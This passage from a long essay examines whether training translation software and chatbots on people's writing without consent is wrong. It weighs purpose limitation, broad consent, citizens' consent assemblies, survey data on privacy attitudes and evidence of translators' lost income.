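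The patients trusted the hospital to use their recordings for medicine, and others may refuse to volunteer if hospitals break such promises. The insurer also gains power over its callers, because it can guess at an illness they haven't mentioned. Those callers never gave the hospital anything, so the patients' consent could not have covered the harm to them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want to limit the finished model, as well as the recordings, to the purposes for which the data was collected. Nobody could train, use or pass on a model for any other purpose.

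Marta answered the question about mites to help a beekeeper. A chatbot that answers other people's questions about mites is closer to that purpose than a system that translates hotel websites, so she may have a better complaint against translation software than against chatbots. But a professional translator writes a translation to carry meaning into another language, which is also what translation software is for, so the translator may have a better complaint against chatbots. Purpose limitation can therefore separate the two technologies, but it doesn't always favour translation.

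Whether agreeing to one use covers another depends on how broadly one describes the purpose the writer agreed to. The purpose of a forum post could be described as "helping people understand things", which would cover both systems, or as "answering this person on this forum", which would cover neither. The law has to settle on one description, but in moral argument each side can choose the one that suits it.

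Some big-data enthusiasts consider the principle of purpose limitation out of date and would like to abolish it, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), which also notes that machine learning exists to find patterns nobody anticipated. If developers can't know what they will find, they can hardly name the purpose beforehand. *Zweckbindung revisited*, whose title uses the German word for purpose limitation, responds that the principle's inventors knew data processing has no purpose of its own and created the rule to impose one. They intended it to be inconvenient for people who collect data before deciding what to do with it.

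### Agreeing to uses nobody knows yet

Medical researchers have faced this problem with biobanks, which store blood and tissue samples for studies that no one has yet designed. Donors consent when they give the sample, perhaps decades before some of its uses. Many biobanks ask for "broad consent", a single agreement to a range of future research.

Manson sees nothing strange in this. If you lend someone your car, you don't know every turn they will take, and they needn't ring you before each one. If you ask someone for five red apples, any five red ones will do, but green ones won't. Consent can likewise leave details open and still have limits. A donor can agree to research without knowing which studies will follow, but she has not thereby agreed that the biobank may sell her data or give it to the police or to insurers. Manson adds that medical ethics usually demands *informed* consent,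 which requires researchers to provide specific information, and broad consent may fall short of that.

A writer could also give broad consent, for example to "research on language" or to "training translation systems, but nothing that writes in my style". A single signature could even cover both translation systems and chatbots. But publishing a blog doesn't involve signing anything, as donating to a biobank does. Reddit's user agreement comes closer to signed consent, but its clause on training "AI and machine learning models" limits the method and puts almost no limit on the purpose, so it would cover the biobank's research and the insurer's hotline equally well.

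Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that AI companies cannot rely on the biobanks' argument for broad consent. In their view, people accept broad consent because medical research does enough good to outweigh the donors' interest in control, and a company that reuses data for private gain cannot assume the same of its own work. This objection works against anyone who cites public benefit in place of specific information, but it doesn't apply to Manson's simpler point that a person can knowingly agree to a wide range of uses, including commercial ones.

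Pistilli and Trevelin go further and argue that consent to training cannot cover what a model later produces. They imagine a voice actor who makes recordings for a system that will narrate audiobooks. The same model could speak in her voice to endorse a politician, give financial advice or spread hatred, and no consent form could list everything it might say. The agreement also weakens over time, because developers keep adapting the model, later companies may not have the original data and so cannot contact the people in it, and the model's output becomes training material for new models. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which a person freely agrees to something that leaves her less free later, for example because a synthetic version of her is in circulation.

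The actor has a strong case against hate speech in her voice because agreeing to narrate novels never included it, and she would object even if a human mimic performed it. Unpredictability alone doesn't void her consent, since people can agree to lend a car without knowing everything the borrower will do with it. A contract can rule out such uses. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has made agreements with two AI voice companies that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how their voices are used, though Pistilli and Trevelin are unsure how much protection this offers. The argument is stronger for a novelist whose style users can request by name than for Marta, because one blog post among billions doesn't give a chatbot anything recognisable as hers.

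Contributors can make a more informed choice about training translation software than about training general-purpose AI. The translation software's output is unpredictable too, and an arms manufacturer may end up using it, as Moorkens's imaginary Translator A discovered. But a company can tell contributors in one sentence that the software translates customers' texts, so they can accept or refuse with a fair idea of what they are helping to build.

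No one can tell a writer in advance everything a general-purpose model will be used for. According to Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, lawmakers negotiating the EU's AI Act defined a general-purpose system as one that people can adapt to many applications for which nobody specifically designed it. A developer could describe the purpose of training as "building a general-purpose model", and a writer could knowingly agree to that, much as an author can give up all rights in a book. But she would then have agreed to nearly every use, and could not complain later that a particular one went too far.

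The alternative is to narrow the model's purpose. Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule, developers would have to declare a purpose that matched the one the data was collected for, and everyone who reused the model would have to keep to it. For risky models, an authority could enforce this by requiring the developer to run the model only on its own servers, so that nobody else had a copy. A model trained on subtitles that researchers had gathered for translation could then be used to translate films but not to write scripts.

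For text from the open web, this rule would be drastic. People published that text for many purposes, but rarely to supply a general-purpose model. Either developers would have to stop building such models from it, or regulators would have to accept purposes so broad that they limited nothing. The problem also predates chatbots, since a blogger who had agreed only to translation in 2006 would already have had grounds to complain about the other uses of Google's word counts.

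### Could a group consent for everyone?

If individuals can't foresee the uses and developers can't find the individuals, perhaps a group could decide. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", modelled on Ireland's citizens' assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage. Organisers of such assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and choose between 30 and 200 by lottery, so that the members resemble the population. Members of a consent assembly would hear from companies and independent experts, discuss one purpose at a time, then accept the use of the data, accept it on conditions or refuse it. The organisers would pass on only recommendations that at least 75% of members supported. If the technology changed, a new assembly would meet.

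One of their two examples concerns AI training. A start-up offers to pay several websites for pictures their users uploaded. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before anyone had heard of image generators. The assembly includes people who never uploaded anything, because they may appear in other people's photographs. It refuses the offer, arguing that the old consent did not cover a technology the users could not have foreseen.

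Kyi and colleagues invented this assembly to show how the process might work, and asked an expert on citizens' assemblies to check that it was realistic. Its refusal is therefore not evidence of what real members would decide. The proposal is still useful because assemblies would consider purposes separately, so one could approve translation while another rejected chatbots. Writers on the web have never had that choice.

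A group cannot normally waive an individual's claim. According to Manson, a person's consent can usually waive only the duties that others owe to that person. Parents can agree to medical treatment for their own young children, but not for the neighbours'. A hundred strangers chosen by lottery have no such authority over Marta. Suppose their assembly perfectly represents a million writers and approves chatbot training by 75 to 25. The developer would then be using the work of 250,000 people who would have said no.

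Kyi and colleagues admit that their scheme reduces individual autonomy, and suggest letting people opt out of an assembly's decision. That helps people who hear about the decision, but for everyone else it is only a default. It would be a better default than one set by the company that wants the data, because informed people with no stake in the company would have chosen it. But someone who has never heard of the assembly has not consented to anything, just as a shop owner has not refused AI training because Shoptet switched a setting on.

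Kyi and colleagues compare assemblies to trade unions and to elected parliaments. A union bargains for workers who have joined it or at least share an employer, and bloggers have done nothing similar. The comparison with parliaments is better, but parliaments make rules that bind people who disagree, rather than consenting on citizens' behalf. Manson draws a similar distinction between personal consent and the "building consent" that an official grants for a new house. The official has to apply public criteria and can't decide on a whim, as you can when you lend your camera.

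An assembly's approval would be more like building consent. It could help to show that a fair procedure had found good enough reasons to override Marta's claim, but not that she had given it up. Those reasons would have to take into account what machine translators or chatbots do for people and what the writers lose.

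## When asked, do people say the purpose matters?

Surveys can show whether people who accept one use of their words object to another. People seem to care much more about the purpose when asked about it directly than in experiments where they rate short scenarios whose details vary at random.

### Thirty scenarios about ChatGPT

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each read 30 scenarios in which an outside party, such as a hospital, an insurance company or a big technology company, received their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the kind of conversation, whether the user was asked or told about the sharing, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether software had removed identifying details. The eight purposes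 included training future AI models, personalising advertising and fighting terrorism. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the use was appropriate and, separately, that it would concern them.

Because the details varied at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. Each purpose appeared in about 1,125 of the 9,000 scenarios, with the recipients and safeguards spread evenly among them. If people minded training more than other purposes, they would rate the training scenarios lower on average. The table shows some of the estimated effects on appropriateness ratings. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect.

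| Change to the scenario | Effect in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose, compared with improving people's experience of AI** | | |
| Training future AI models | −0.38 | 0.74 |
| Personalising advertising | −0.71 | 0.54 |
| Fighting terrorism | −1.41 | 0.21 |
| **Recipient, compared with a hospital** | | |
| An insurance company | +0.32 | 0.77 |
| **Permission, compared with asking the user in advance** | | |
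| Telling the user without asking | −0.37 | 0.60 |
| Not telling the user | −4.15 | below 0.001 |
| **Safeguards, compared with having them** | | |
| Not making the conversations anonymous | −1.36 | 0.02 |
| Leaving in identifying details | −2.03 | below 0.001 |

Purpose made no detectable difference to the rating. The estimate for training has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so people may dislike training slightly more than improving the product, but probably not by more than 3 points. Not telling the user lowered the rating by 4.15 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5.

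Tran and colleagues' figures support the conclusion that people mind not being told, which is narrower than the paper's own conclusion that informed consent matters to them. Telling users without asking scored almost as well as asking. The scenarios also didn't say how the user had answered, so some participants may have imagined agreeing, and others may have imagined a company that asked and then ignored the reply.

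Even not telling users has a small effect compared with people's general dislike of the sharing. A scenario with every safeguard, in which a hospital received anonymous conversations after asking the user, scored about 41 out of 100. Without the notice and the two safeguards, it would score about 34. Someone who thinks no outsider should have her conversations has little reason to care why the outsider wants them. These results may not apply to chatbot training, which often involves no outsider. Google, for example, trains its models on people's conversations with Gemini.

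### The same people, asked directly

Before seeing the scenarios, the same 300 people answered direct questions about which uses of their chat history they would allow. The scale again ran from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

| Use of the chat history | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| More personalised answers from a chatbot | 62.9 |
| Better search results | 47.7 |
| Better product recommendations | 46.9 |
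| Better moderation of their social media | 32.6 |
| More popularity for their social media posts | 26.6 |

The 21-point gap between search results and social media posts is five times as large as the effect of telling the user nothing in the scenarios. Yet a few minutes later, the same people gave almost the same ratings to training, advertising and fighting terrorism.

Part of the explanation may be that the direct questions changed more than the purpose. Each one offered the user a benefit, and promoting someone's posts suggests that a social network would get the conversations, so people who gave that use a low score could have been expressing distrust of the network. The uses were also easier to compare in the direct questions, which differed only in a phrase, than in the scenarios, where the purpose was one of seven details.

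Participants may also have missed the purpose. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues made people spend at least five seconds on each scenario, but they dropped the rule because it made the survey much longer and participants disliked it. The added time suggests that many people would otherwise have spent less than five seconds on the five sentences. The first sentence gave the purpose, the recipient and the location, and the last three gave the three details that affected the ratings. Someone who skipped to the end of each scenario would have produced much the same results. Otherwise, it is hard to explain why people would trust an insurance company with their conversations as much as a hospital.

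In April 2025 Tran and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses and planned analysis, which lets readers check whether they later changed the plan to fit the results. The direct questions were not in that plan, which weakens the evidence from them. Tran and colleagues also changed the planned statistical model for the scenarios. They consider the new model more cautious, and more likely to miss a real effect than to report a false one.

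Several entries in the published tables look like misprints. The row for telling users without asking has a test statistic of −5.42, but its other figures imply −0.52. Two rows about the recipient's location repeat numbers from the rows about the type of recipient. The p-value for anonymity is printed as below 0.001, but the rest of the row implies about 0.02, which is the value given above. The figures for purpose are consistent with one another, so these errors don't affect the main result.

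### Posts on Facebook and Twitter

Tran and colleagues took much of their method from an earlier survey about researchers' use of Facebook posts. Its respondents were 350 American Facebook users, three quarters of them women, who each rated 35 scenarios in 2019. Purpose had a small effect on their concern. Concern was 1.7 points higher when the researchers wanted to analyse a person's network of friends than when they wanted to improve the user's experience, and 1.4 points higher when they wanted to assess mental health or predict behaviour. Purpose had no detectable effect on how appropriate respondents found the scenarios.

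Permission mattered more. Scenarios in which researchers never told people scored 4.4 points lower on appropriateness than those in which they asked for consent first, close to the 4.15 points for ChatGPT conversations. It is less clear whether asking first is better than telling people afterwards. Asking scored 2.6 points higher in the statistical estimates but 2.5 points lower in the plain averages printed beside them. Never telling people scored lowest in both.

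In July 2016, 268 people with public Twitter accounts answered questions about academic research that uses tweets. From a list of conditions that might change how they felt about a researcher using one of their own tweets, 67% chose whether the researcher asked permission, 57% what the study was about, and 45% who was doing it. Although 65% thought researchers should not use tweets without permission, only 14% said they would refuse if a university researcher asked for one of theirs, while 53% would agree and 33% said it would depend. Many of them would say yes if asked but object to not being asked.

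In both periods, people said purpose mattered when researchers asked them directly, but their ratings of scenarios hardly changed when the purpose did. Direct questions may exaggerate how much purpose matters, because few people like to say they don't care what others do with their data. Scenarios probably understate it if people read them quickly. The older surveys also concerned academic research, which people may judge differently from a company's product.

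### When the reason given is training

In *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025) more directly tested training as a reason for sharing conversations. They gave 721 people from 41 countries ten scenarios each. In some, Bob asks ChatGPT how to prepare for an important change in his life (in one version, treatment for lung cancer). In others, he tells a chatbot his symptoms to book a doctor. The service then asks him to share the conversation. It either gives no reason or says it wants to train its software further or improve its protection of health information.

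Participants moved a slider to choose how heavily a program should disguise Bob's words before he shared them. In 59% of cases they left the text as it was. The reason for sharing explained only about 0.1% of the variation in their choices. Participants chose detectably different settings when the reason was protecting health information than when no reason was given, but their choices when the reason was training did not differ detectably from those in either case.

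How the program disguised the text had about twenty times as much influence as the reason. Some versions turned Bob's message into nonsense, and many people preferred a readable message to a private one. They also couldn't use the slider to refuse, so the experiment measured how much privacy they wanted when sharing, not whether they approved of the use.

One participant was more comfortable sharing with the booking service than with ChatGPT, and disliked the idea of ChatGPT training on the data. But the booking service also gave training as its reason in about a third of its scenarios. Overall, people left the text unaltered in 62% of the booking scenarios and 56% of the ChatGPT ones. The gap could mean that people mind training less when the system has a narrow job, which would support treating translation software differently from chatbots. But Bob's messages to the two services also differed,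 so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

### Training without permission

Other researchers have asked about consent to training but have not varied the purpose of the training. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI whether companies should be able to train models on "publicly available data" without explicit informed consent.

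| | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 90% | 4% |
| AI researchers and developers | 64% | 31% |

Loakman and Lin discuss these answers as views about copyrighted material. But the question gave social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos as examples and did not mention copyright, so some respondents may have been thinking of privacy. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners are more tolerant because tracing rights holders is a burden and faster research can advance their careers. Even so, nearly two thirds of practitioners opposed training without consent.

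The percentages don't describe any wider population. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a site where people fill in one another's surveys. Most respondents lived in Europe, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. The group was also more pessimistic about AI than the American public. In the long term, 10% expected AI to have a good effect on society, compared with 17% in a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 Americans.

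Taken literally, the question covers translation software, since companies train that on public text too. More than half of the public respondents used translation tools in their free time and 90% opposed training without consent, so at least 40% must have done both. Some of these people may not have known how translation software is trained, or may have thought only of chatbots when they answered. Others may object to how both kinds of tool are trained and use them anyway. More than half of the public respondents also used chatbots, so we cannot infer from people's use of a tool that they approve of how developers trained it.

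Two representative polls also show little support for training on personal data without permission, though campaign groups commissioned both. In one, noyb (2025), a European privacy group in dispute with Meta, had the Gallup Institute survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training, though some of the other 93% may have been indifferent rather than opposed. Meta had announced the training by email to Facebook users and by notification to Instagram users, but only about 40% of each group remembered the message. If people mainly object to not knowing, as the scenario experiments suggest, a notice that most of them miss will do little to satisfy them.

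For the group People vs Big Tech, YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, Ireland, Spain and Poland about training AI on personal data without asking permission first, even if people could opt out later. Between 73% and 87% in each country opposed it (Palstra, 2026, *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*). The group published the results while campaigning against a change to EU law, but because the question mentioned opting out, they count against the claim that an opt-out satisfies most people. They don't show that most people would refuse if asked. Like the Twitter users, some may insist on being asked and then agree.

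Authors are at least as opposed. *FicSim* (2025), a paper about a collection of fan fiction, cites a 2023 Authors Guild survey in which 96% of authors objected to AI training on their work without their explicit consent. The researchers compiled the collection to measure how similar long stories are. They wrote to each author through Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction site, and let authors withdraw consent at any time. After consulting members of fan communities, they promised not to train models on the stories, and they require other researchers who use the collection to do the same.

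The arrangement permits one computer use of a story and rules out another, which is the kind of distinction Marta wants to draw between Translate and Gemini. It also shows that researchers can ask for such limited permission, at least when a collection is small enough for them to write to every author. But the researchers did not ask a comparable group for permission to train, so nobody can tell how many authors would have agreed without the promise.

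### An experiment on translators and chatbots

None of these surveys had people compare a machine translator with a chatbot, though such an experiment would not be difficult. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that compares the two directly, but an older or less visible one may exist.

Each participant would read about a company that trains either a translator or a chatbot on someone's writing. The writing would be either a public blog post or something the writer had typed into the service. The company would ask the writer for permission, tell her without asking, or say nothing. The twelve resulting versions should otherwise be identical, with the same company name and privacy safeguards. Each should explain in a sentence or two how the system learns from people's writing, because many participants won't know that translators do. Each should also be short enough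 that every participant notices which system it describes.

Participants would rate how appropriate the training was from 0 to 100. In Tran and colleagues' survey, the ratings had a standard deviation of 31.3 points, which means that they varied a great deal. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 points between translators and chatbots, at the usual 5% threshold for significance. If each person rates one version, the number of people they need for each system is

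2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 31.3² / 4² ≈ 960

or about 1,920 in total. A larger difference would need far fewer people.

If participants rated the two systems equally low when the company said nothing, that would suggest people accepted translation training mainly because they hadn't heard of it. If they rated the translator much higher, even after learning how it was trained, they would be drawing the distinction that premise 3 rules out. They might be wrong to draw it, but critics of chatbots could no longer be accused of inventing it after the fact. Researchers could then vary what each system does to find out which feature people care about.

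After the first rating, each person would read the same scenario with the other system. Half would start with the translator and half with the chatbot, so the researchers could see whether the order changed their answers. If people rated the chatbot higher after approving of the translator, that would suggest they found the consistency argument persuasive. If they rated the translator lower after condemning the chatbot, they would be applying the same argument in the other direction and deciding that translation companies should have asked for consent too.

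## Does it matter that the system competes with the people it learned from?

People who accept translation software and object to chatbots most often point to competition. A chatbot can write the kind of thing that many people in its training data write for a living, whereas nobody feared that Google Translate would publish a novel. In steps, the argument is:

1. Developers trained chatbots on people's writing without those people's consent.
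2. Chatbots take paid or valued work from many of them.
3. It is wrong to use a person's work, without her consent, to build something that takes her work away.
4. Translation software did not take work from the people it learned from.

The first three premises imply that developers wronged the writers whom chatbots displace, and the fourth lets translation off.

Premise 3 needs a defence, because competition by itself rarely wrongs anyone. If a neighbour learns from Marta's blog how to get bees through the winter and then outsells her at the market, she loses customers, but he hasn't wronged her. A defence of the premise would have to show why a company with a chatbot is different.

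### Three complaints

Some writers complain that they have lost income. Some complain that a company has gained unfairly from their work, which philosophers call exploitation. Others resent having been made to help replace themselves.

People may lose work to a system, have a company profit from their writing, or be made to help train their replacement. These often go together, but each can occur alone. A copywriter whose work never appeared online can still lose commissions to a chatbot. A company can profit from a retired chemist's forum posts without costing him any money. An employee whose firm makes her train her successor may resent it even if she leaves with a generous pension.

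In *AI scraping & “publicly available web data”*, the lawyer and writer Matthew Butterick combines the first two complaints. He imagines a website run by a language model that has learned enough from his writing to give readers what they would have come to his site for, in different words. He would lose the visitors his business depends on, though nobody had plagiarised him. If a person deliberately built such a substitute from his work, he would call it a "ripoff".

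His example shows that the complaint doesn't depend on memorisation. But the human copyist sets out to replace Butterick in particular, while the developer of a general chatbot has probably never heard of him. The developer may foresee that some writers will lose readers, which is worse than not knowing but different from targeting them.

### A novelist, a forum commenter and a translator

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) lists exploitation separately from coercion, deception and domination, so a company could exploit writers without forcing or deceiving anyone. Philosophers disagree about what exploitation is. Some define it as taking an unfairly large share of the gains from dealing with someone, others as using someone's weak position to get something out of them.

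Suppose a driver stuck in the snow at midnight pays $2,000 for a tow that normally costs $100. The tow-truck owner acts wrongly under both accounts, under one because of the price and under the other because he took advantage of her having nobody else to call. If a rich man pays the $2,000 because he can't be bothered to ring another garage, only the price is objectionable. If an employer seeks out people who are afraid to refuse overtime, then pays them the proper rate, the employer acts wrongly only under the vulnerability account.

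A novelist whose books helped to train a chatbot got nothing for them, so she has a case on the unfair-division account. She may be owed very little, judging by the invented figures for Lanier's payment scheme, and it is hard to say what share would be fair. The vulnerability account fits her badly, because the developer never made her an offer that she was too weak to refuse. She couldn't keep pirated copies of her books out of the training data, but every victim of theft is vulnerable in that sense, so the word "exploitation" would add nothing.

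Marta answered the question about mites for free, and Google pays Reddit, not her, for such answers. If that is unfair, Reddit is at least as much to blame as Google. But she never wanted money. She got other people's answers in return, and she can now ask a chatbot her own questions for free. Google also has no power over her.

But she could lose the forum itself. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a study mainly about translators, also looked at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and found signs that ChatGPT had replaced some of the help its members gave one another. That is a loss of valued work, though it won't appear in wage statistics.

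The translator fits both accounts. An agency paid her a price meant for a single use of her sentences, then trained a system on them that lowers what it pays her for the next job. If she depends on the agency, she has to take the lower rate. A 2026 Financial Times newsletter, *How AI has de-skilled translation*, described how agencies had stopped paying people to translate subtitles from scratch and begun paying them to correct a machine's version. One large agency cut its offer to Petr Čermoch, who translates television into Czech, from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video, so he would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, finds thorough checking "two or three times harder" than translating, for half the pay.

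Translators are therefore the clearest case of exploitation, and their case involves translation software at least as much as chatbots. But the exploiter is often the translation agency, and the system's developer may be a different company that never dealt with the translator.

### Theft of labour

In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze (2024) defends artists' charge of theft against image generators, arguing that developers steal creative labour. The developers haven't stolen the pictures in the ordinary sense, since the artists still have them, and the generators seldom reproduce a whole picture.

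The argument comes from John Locke. People own themselves, so they own their labour. When they mix that labour with materials that are free to everyone, they own the result. An artist's free materials are language, ideas, stories and techniques, and her picture belongs to her because she made it from them. A developer who trains on the picture is like someone who bakes a cake with grain stolen from a farmer, in that his work doesn't give him a right to what he makes.

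Goetze distinguishes this from Karl Marx's idea of exploitation, in which workers sell their labour to a factory owner for less than it is worth. Artists own their brushes and software, and they did not sell anything to the developers.

Artists also learn from one another's pictures without permission, so if using a picture this way is theft, most art is theft. Goetze gives two main reasons for treating machines differently. First, artists share their work on the understanding that it may inspire other people, and that understanding didn't cover mass collection for training. Second, the machines compete with artists. Locke allowed people to take from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. A generator doesn't use up the pictures it learns from, but it draws on millions of them and works so fast that it ends up "suffocating the competition". Large companies gain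 at the expense of artists, many of whom are already badly paid.

Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion found that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy artist, to a request produced impressive scenes in his style. Rutkowski says that interest in his paid work then fell. The company that makes Stable Diffusion disabled this use of his name after he objected.

Ed Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI systems trained only on material whose creators licensed or approved its use. He says in Marketplace's *The economy and ethics of AI training data* that creators have always accepted that "people will learn from" their work, but did not expect large corporations to collect it and build "scalable systems". The queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reasoned similarly. Several called training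 theft, and they judged other uses of their art partly by what they had expected people to do with it. Rich Skrenta, who runs the web archive Common Crawl, argues however that "robots are people too", so anyone who publishes online without blocking crawlers has agreed to AI training.

Newton-Rex is probably right about what creators expected. His point undermines any claim that they consented, but it doesn't yet show that they were entitled to refuse, because people often lose out to inventions they never expected. It also applies to translation, since a translator in 2005 had no more reason than a novelist to expect a corporation to collect her sentences and build a scalable system from them. Goetze extends the charge to ChatGPT and any other generative system trained without consent, and perhaps to systems that generate nothing. Goetze doesn't discuss Google Translate, but the part of the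 argument about shared understandings implies that Google Translate is wrong too. Only the part about competition could distinguish the two technologies, and only if premise 4 is true.

### What translation software did to translators

Premise 4 is false for translators. To test it, we need evidence from before chatbots could translate, because a translator who loses a job today may be losing it to ChatGPT.

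The most detailed study, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey of the University of Oxford, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States in the years after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. Translator employment did worse in places where people used Google Translate more. Some third factor could have both raised interest in the app and reduced demand for translators. The researchers tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much people use the app but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German skills fell as well.

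In an essay on the study, Frey put the effect at about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than otherwise expected. This is an estimate of slower job growth, not of dismissals. The American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021.

*AI-Driven Labor Substitution* studies a more sudden event, Google's switch to neural translation in 2016 and 2017. Its difference-in-differences method compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same months in a group that the event should not have affected. On a large online labour market, human translators did fewer jobs, both in total and individually. The decline was larger for analytical texts than for those with cultural or emotional content.

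According to the Financial Times, American translators' pay began to fall relative to the average around 2010, and typical pay is now below the average for the first time. Translators' share of all jobs has dropped almost 20% from its peak, mostly in the last five years. These figures cover only employees, but most of the rate cuts fall on freelancers.

On the other side, the labour-data firm Lightcast reported in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) that translation apps had not reduced the number of job advertisements for language professionals. But advertisements don't show what the jobs pay, and freelancers don't find much of their work through them. In *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI Taking Translators' Rice Bowls?"), Fan (2026) reports that the output of China's translation industry shrank in 2025, although the number of people working in it, about 6.9 million,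 was growing by 0.9% a year. The output figure excludes translation sold by technology companies.

Translators' losses have grown since 2022, but chatbots are partly the cause. Qiao, Rui and Xiong found in *AI and Jobs* (2023) that freelance translators had less work and lower earnings after ChatGPT's launch, while freelance web developers had more of both. Their explanation is that improvements in AI help the people in an occupation until the AI reaches a certain level, and hurt them after that. They argue that AI had passed that level in translation but not in web development. The Financial Times reported that new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in two years.

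Surveys of professional associations' members also show losses, but few members answered them:

- **Britain, January 2024.** Of 787 members of the Society of Authors, which has about 12,500, 36% of the translators and 26% of the illustrators said they had lost work to generative AI, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) and The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* adds that 43% of the translators reported lower income because of it.
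- **Belgium, 2024.** Among 114 members of a translators' federation, turnover fell for just over a third and rose for just under a third, as The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* reports.
- **Quebec, November and December 2025.** Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, invited about 2,750 translators, of whom 175 finished the survey. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI translation tools, 29.4% were thinking of it and 52.8% were not.

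Translators who have lost work may be more likely to answer a survey about AI, so these percentages are probably too high for the profession as a whole. The Quebec survey also asked about older translation software and chatbots together, so its results don't show which caused the harm. The case against premise 4 therefore depends mainly on the American study and the one from 2016 and 2017, which both support it using different methods and data.

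For other writers, the evidence of lost work is thinner. In the British survey, 65% of fiction writers expected generative AI to reduce their future income, but that is a forecast. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reviews studies of freelance platforms and mentions one in which demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%. Clients on these platforms mostly buy commercial text, not novels. So premise 2 is better documented for translators than for novelists, who are its usual example.

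### Which authors lose work

Translators supplied only part of the text that translation systems learned from. The rest came from people writing in one language, such as bloggers whose sentences helped the systems produce natural phrases like "heavy rain". Google Translate did not compete with these writers.

| Author | Text supplied to translation systems | Does translation software compete with her? | Does a chatbot? |
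|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Translated sentences | Yes | Yes |
| Copywriter | Ordinary prose | No | Yes |
| Novelist | Ordinary prose, if it was online | No | Perhaps |
| Marta, on the bee forum | Ordinary prose | No | For readers, not for pay |

The objection about competition therefore depends more on which writers are affected than on which technology is used. A copywriter can consistently object to ChatGPT but not to Google Translate, because only ChatGPT threatens her income. A translator can't make that distinction, because Google Translate threatens hers. Nor can a critic who thinks training is wrong whenever the system displaces the people it learned from, since that principle also condemns training translation systems on translators' work.

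The critic could point out that there were few translators, and the total harm does depend on numbers, since chatbots compete with people in many more occupations. But a translator who lost half her income has as strong a complaint as a copywriter who lost half of hers, even if fewer people share it. The small number of translators explains why there was so little protest, but it is a weaker justification for what happened.

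The studies also don't show that the translators who lost work were the same people whose sentences trained the systems. Some must have been, given how agencies used translation memories. Others lost work to systems trained on none of their translations, and they can object to losing income but not to being exploited or to having helped build those systems.

### A model trained only on licensed text

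Kaufman takes this last point much further. If a model's developers used only public-domain and licensed text, the people who sold licences would be content, but a much larger number would still be "out of work without compensation". Writers would lose the same commissions to a chatbot trained on licensed novels as to one trained on pirated novels, if both wrote equally well, so asking for consent would not help them.

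Kaufman admits that fears of mass unemployment from technology have proved wrong so far, but he adds that horses also kept their work through earlier technological changes before eventually losing it. He thinks the best remedy is probably a universal basic income, which would go to displaced people whether or not a developer had used their work.

The objection is a good one against the complaint about livelihood. If chatbots are wrong because people lose work, they are wrong however the developers got the text, and consent is irrelevant. This creates a difficulty for Goetze, who says that an image generator trained on a smaller collection, with the creators' permission, would avoid the ethical faults of current ones. Goetze also says that royalties would not cure the unfair distribution of opportunities, because generators work so fast and on such a scale. But a generator trained with permission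 might be just as fast, and it would then still crowd out human creators even though it had stolen nothing from them.

Kaufman's objection doesn't answer the other two complaints. If developers had paid for licences, they might not be gaining unfairly, and nobody would have helped to build the model against their will.

### Bargaining when one refusal changes nothing

The natural reply to Kaufman is that even if a right to refuse would not remove the harm directly, it would give authors bargaining power. They could demand enough money to make up for the work they would lose, or a promise that the system won't imitate them.

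The reply works well if there is only one author and the company can't do without her. With a million authors it runs into trouble. Suppose a company needs text from any 600,000 writers out of a million and offers each of them $50. If it gets enough text, every writer will lose $2,000 in income, whether or not she signed. One writer's position is then as follows:

| | Enough others sign | Too few others sign |
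|---|---|---|
| She signs | Loses $1,950 | Gains $50 |
| She refuses | Loses $2,000 | Gains nothing |

She is $50 better off signing in either case. Refusing makes financial sense only if she thinks there is more than a one in 40 chance that hers would be the deciding signature, since $50 is a fortieth of $2,000. Among a million writers the chance is minute, so all of them sign. Together they receive $50 million and lose $2 billion, which leaves each of them worse off than if all had refused, even though each consented.

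The Financial Times reports that many experienced translators refuse to correct machine translations at the new, lower rates, and that people with less skill and experience have taken the work. The translators who refused lost income, and the old rates did not return.

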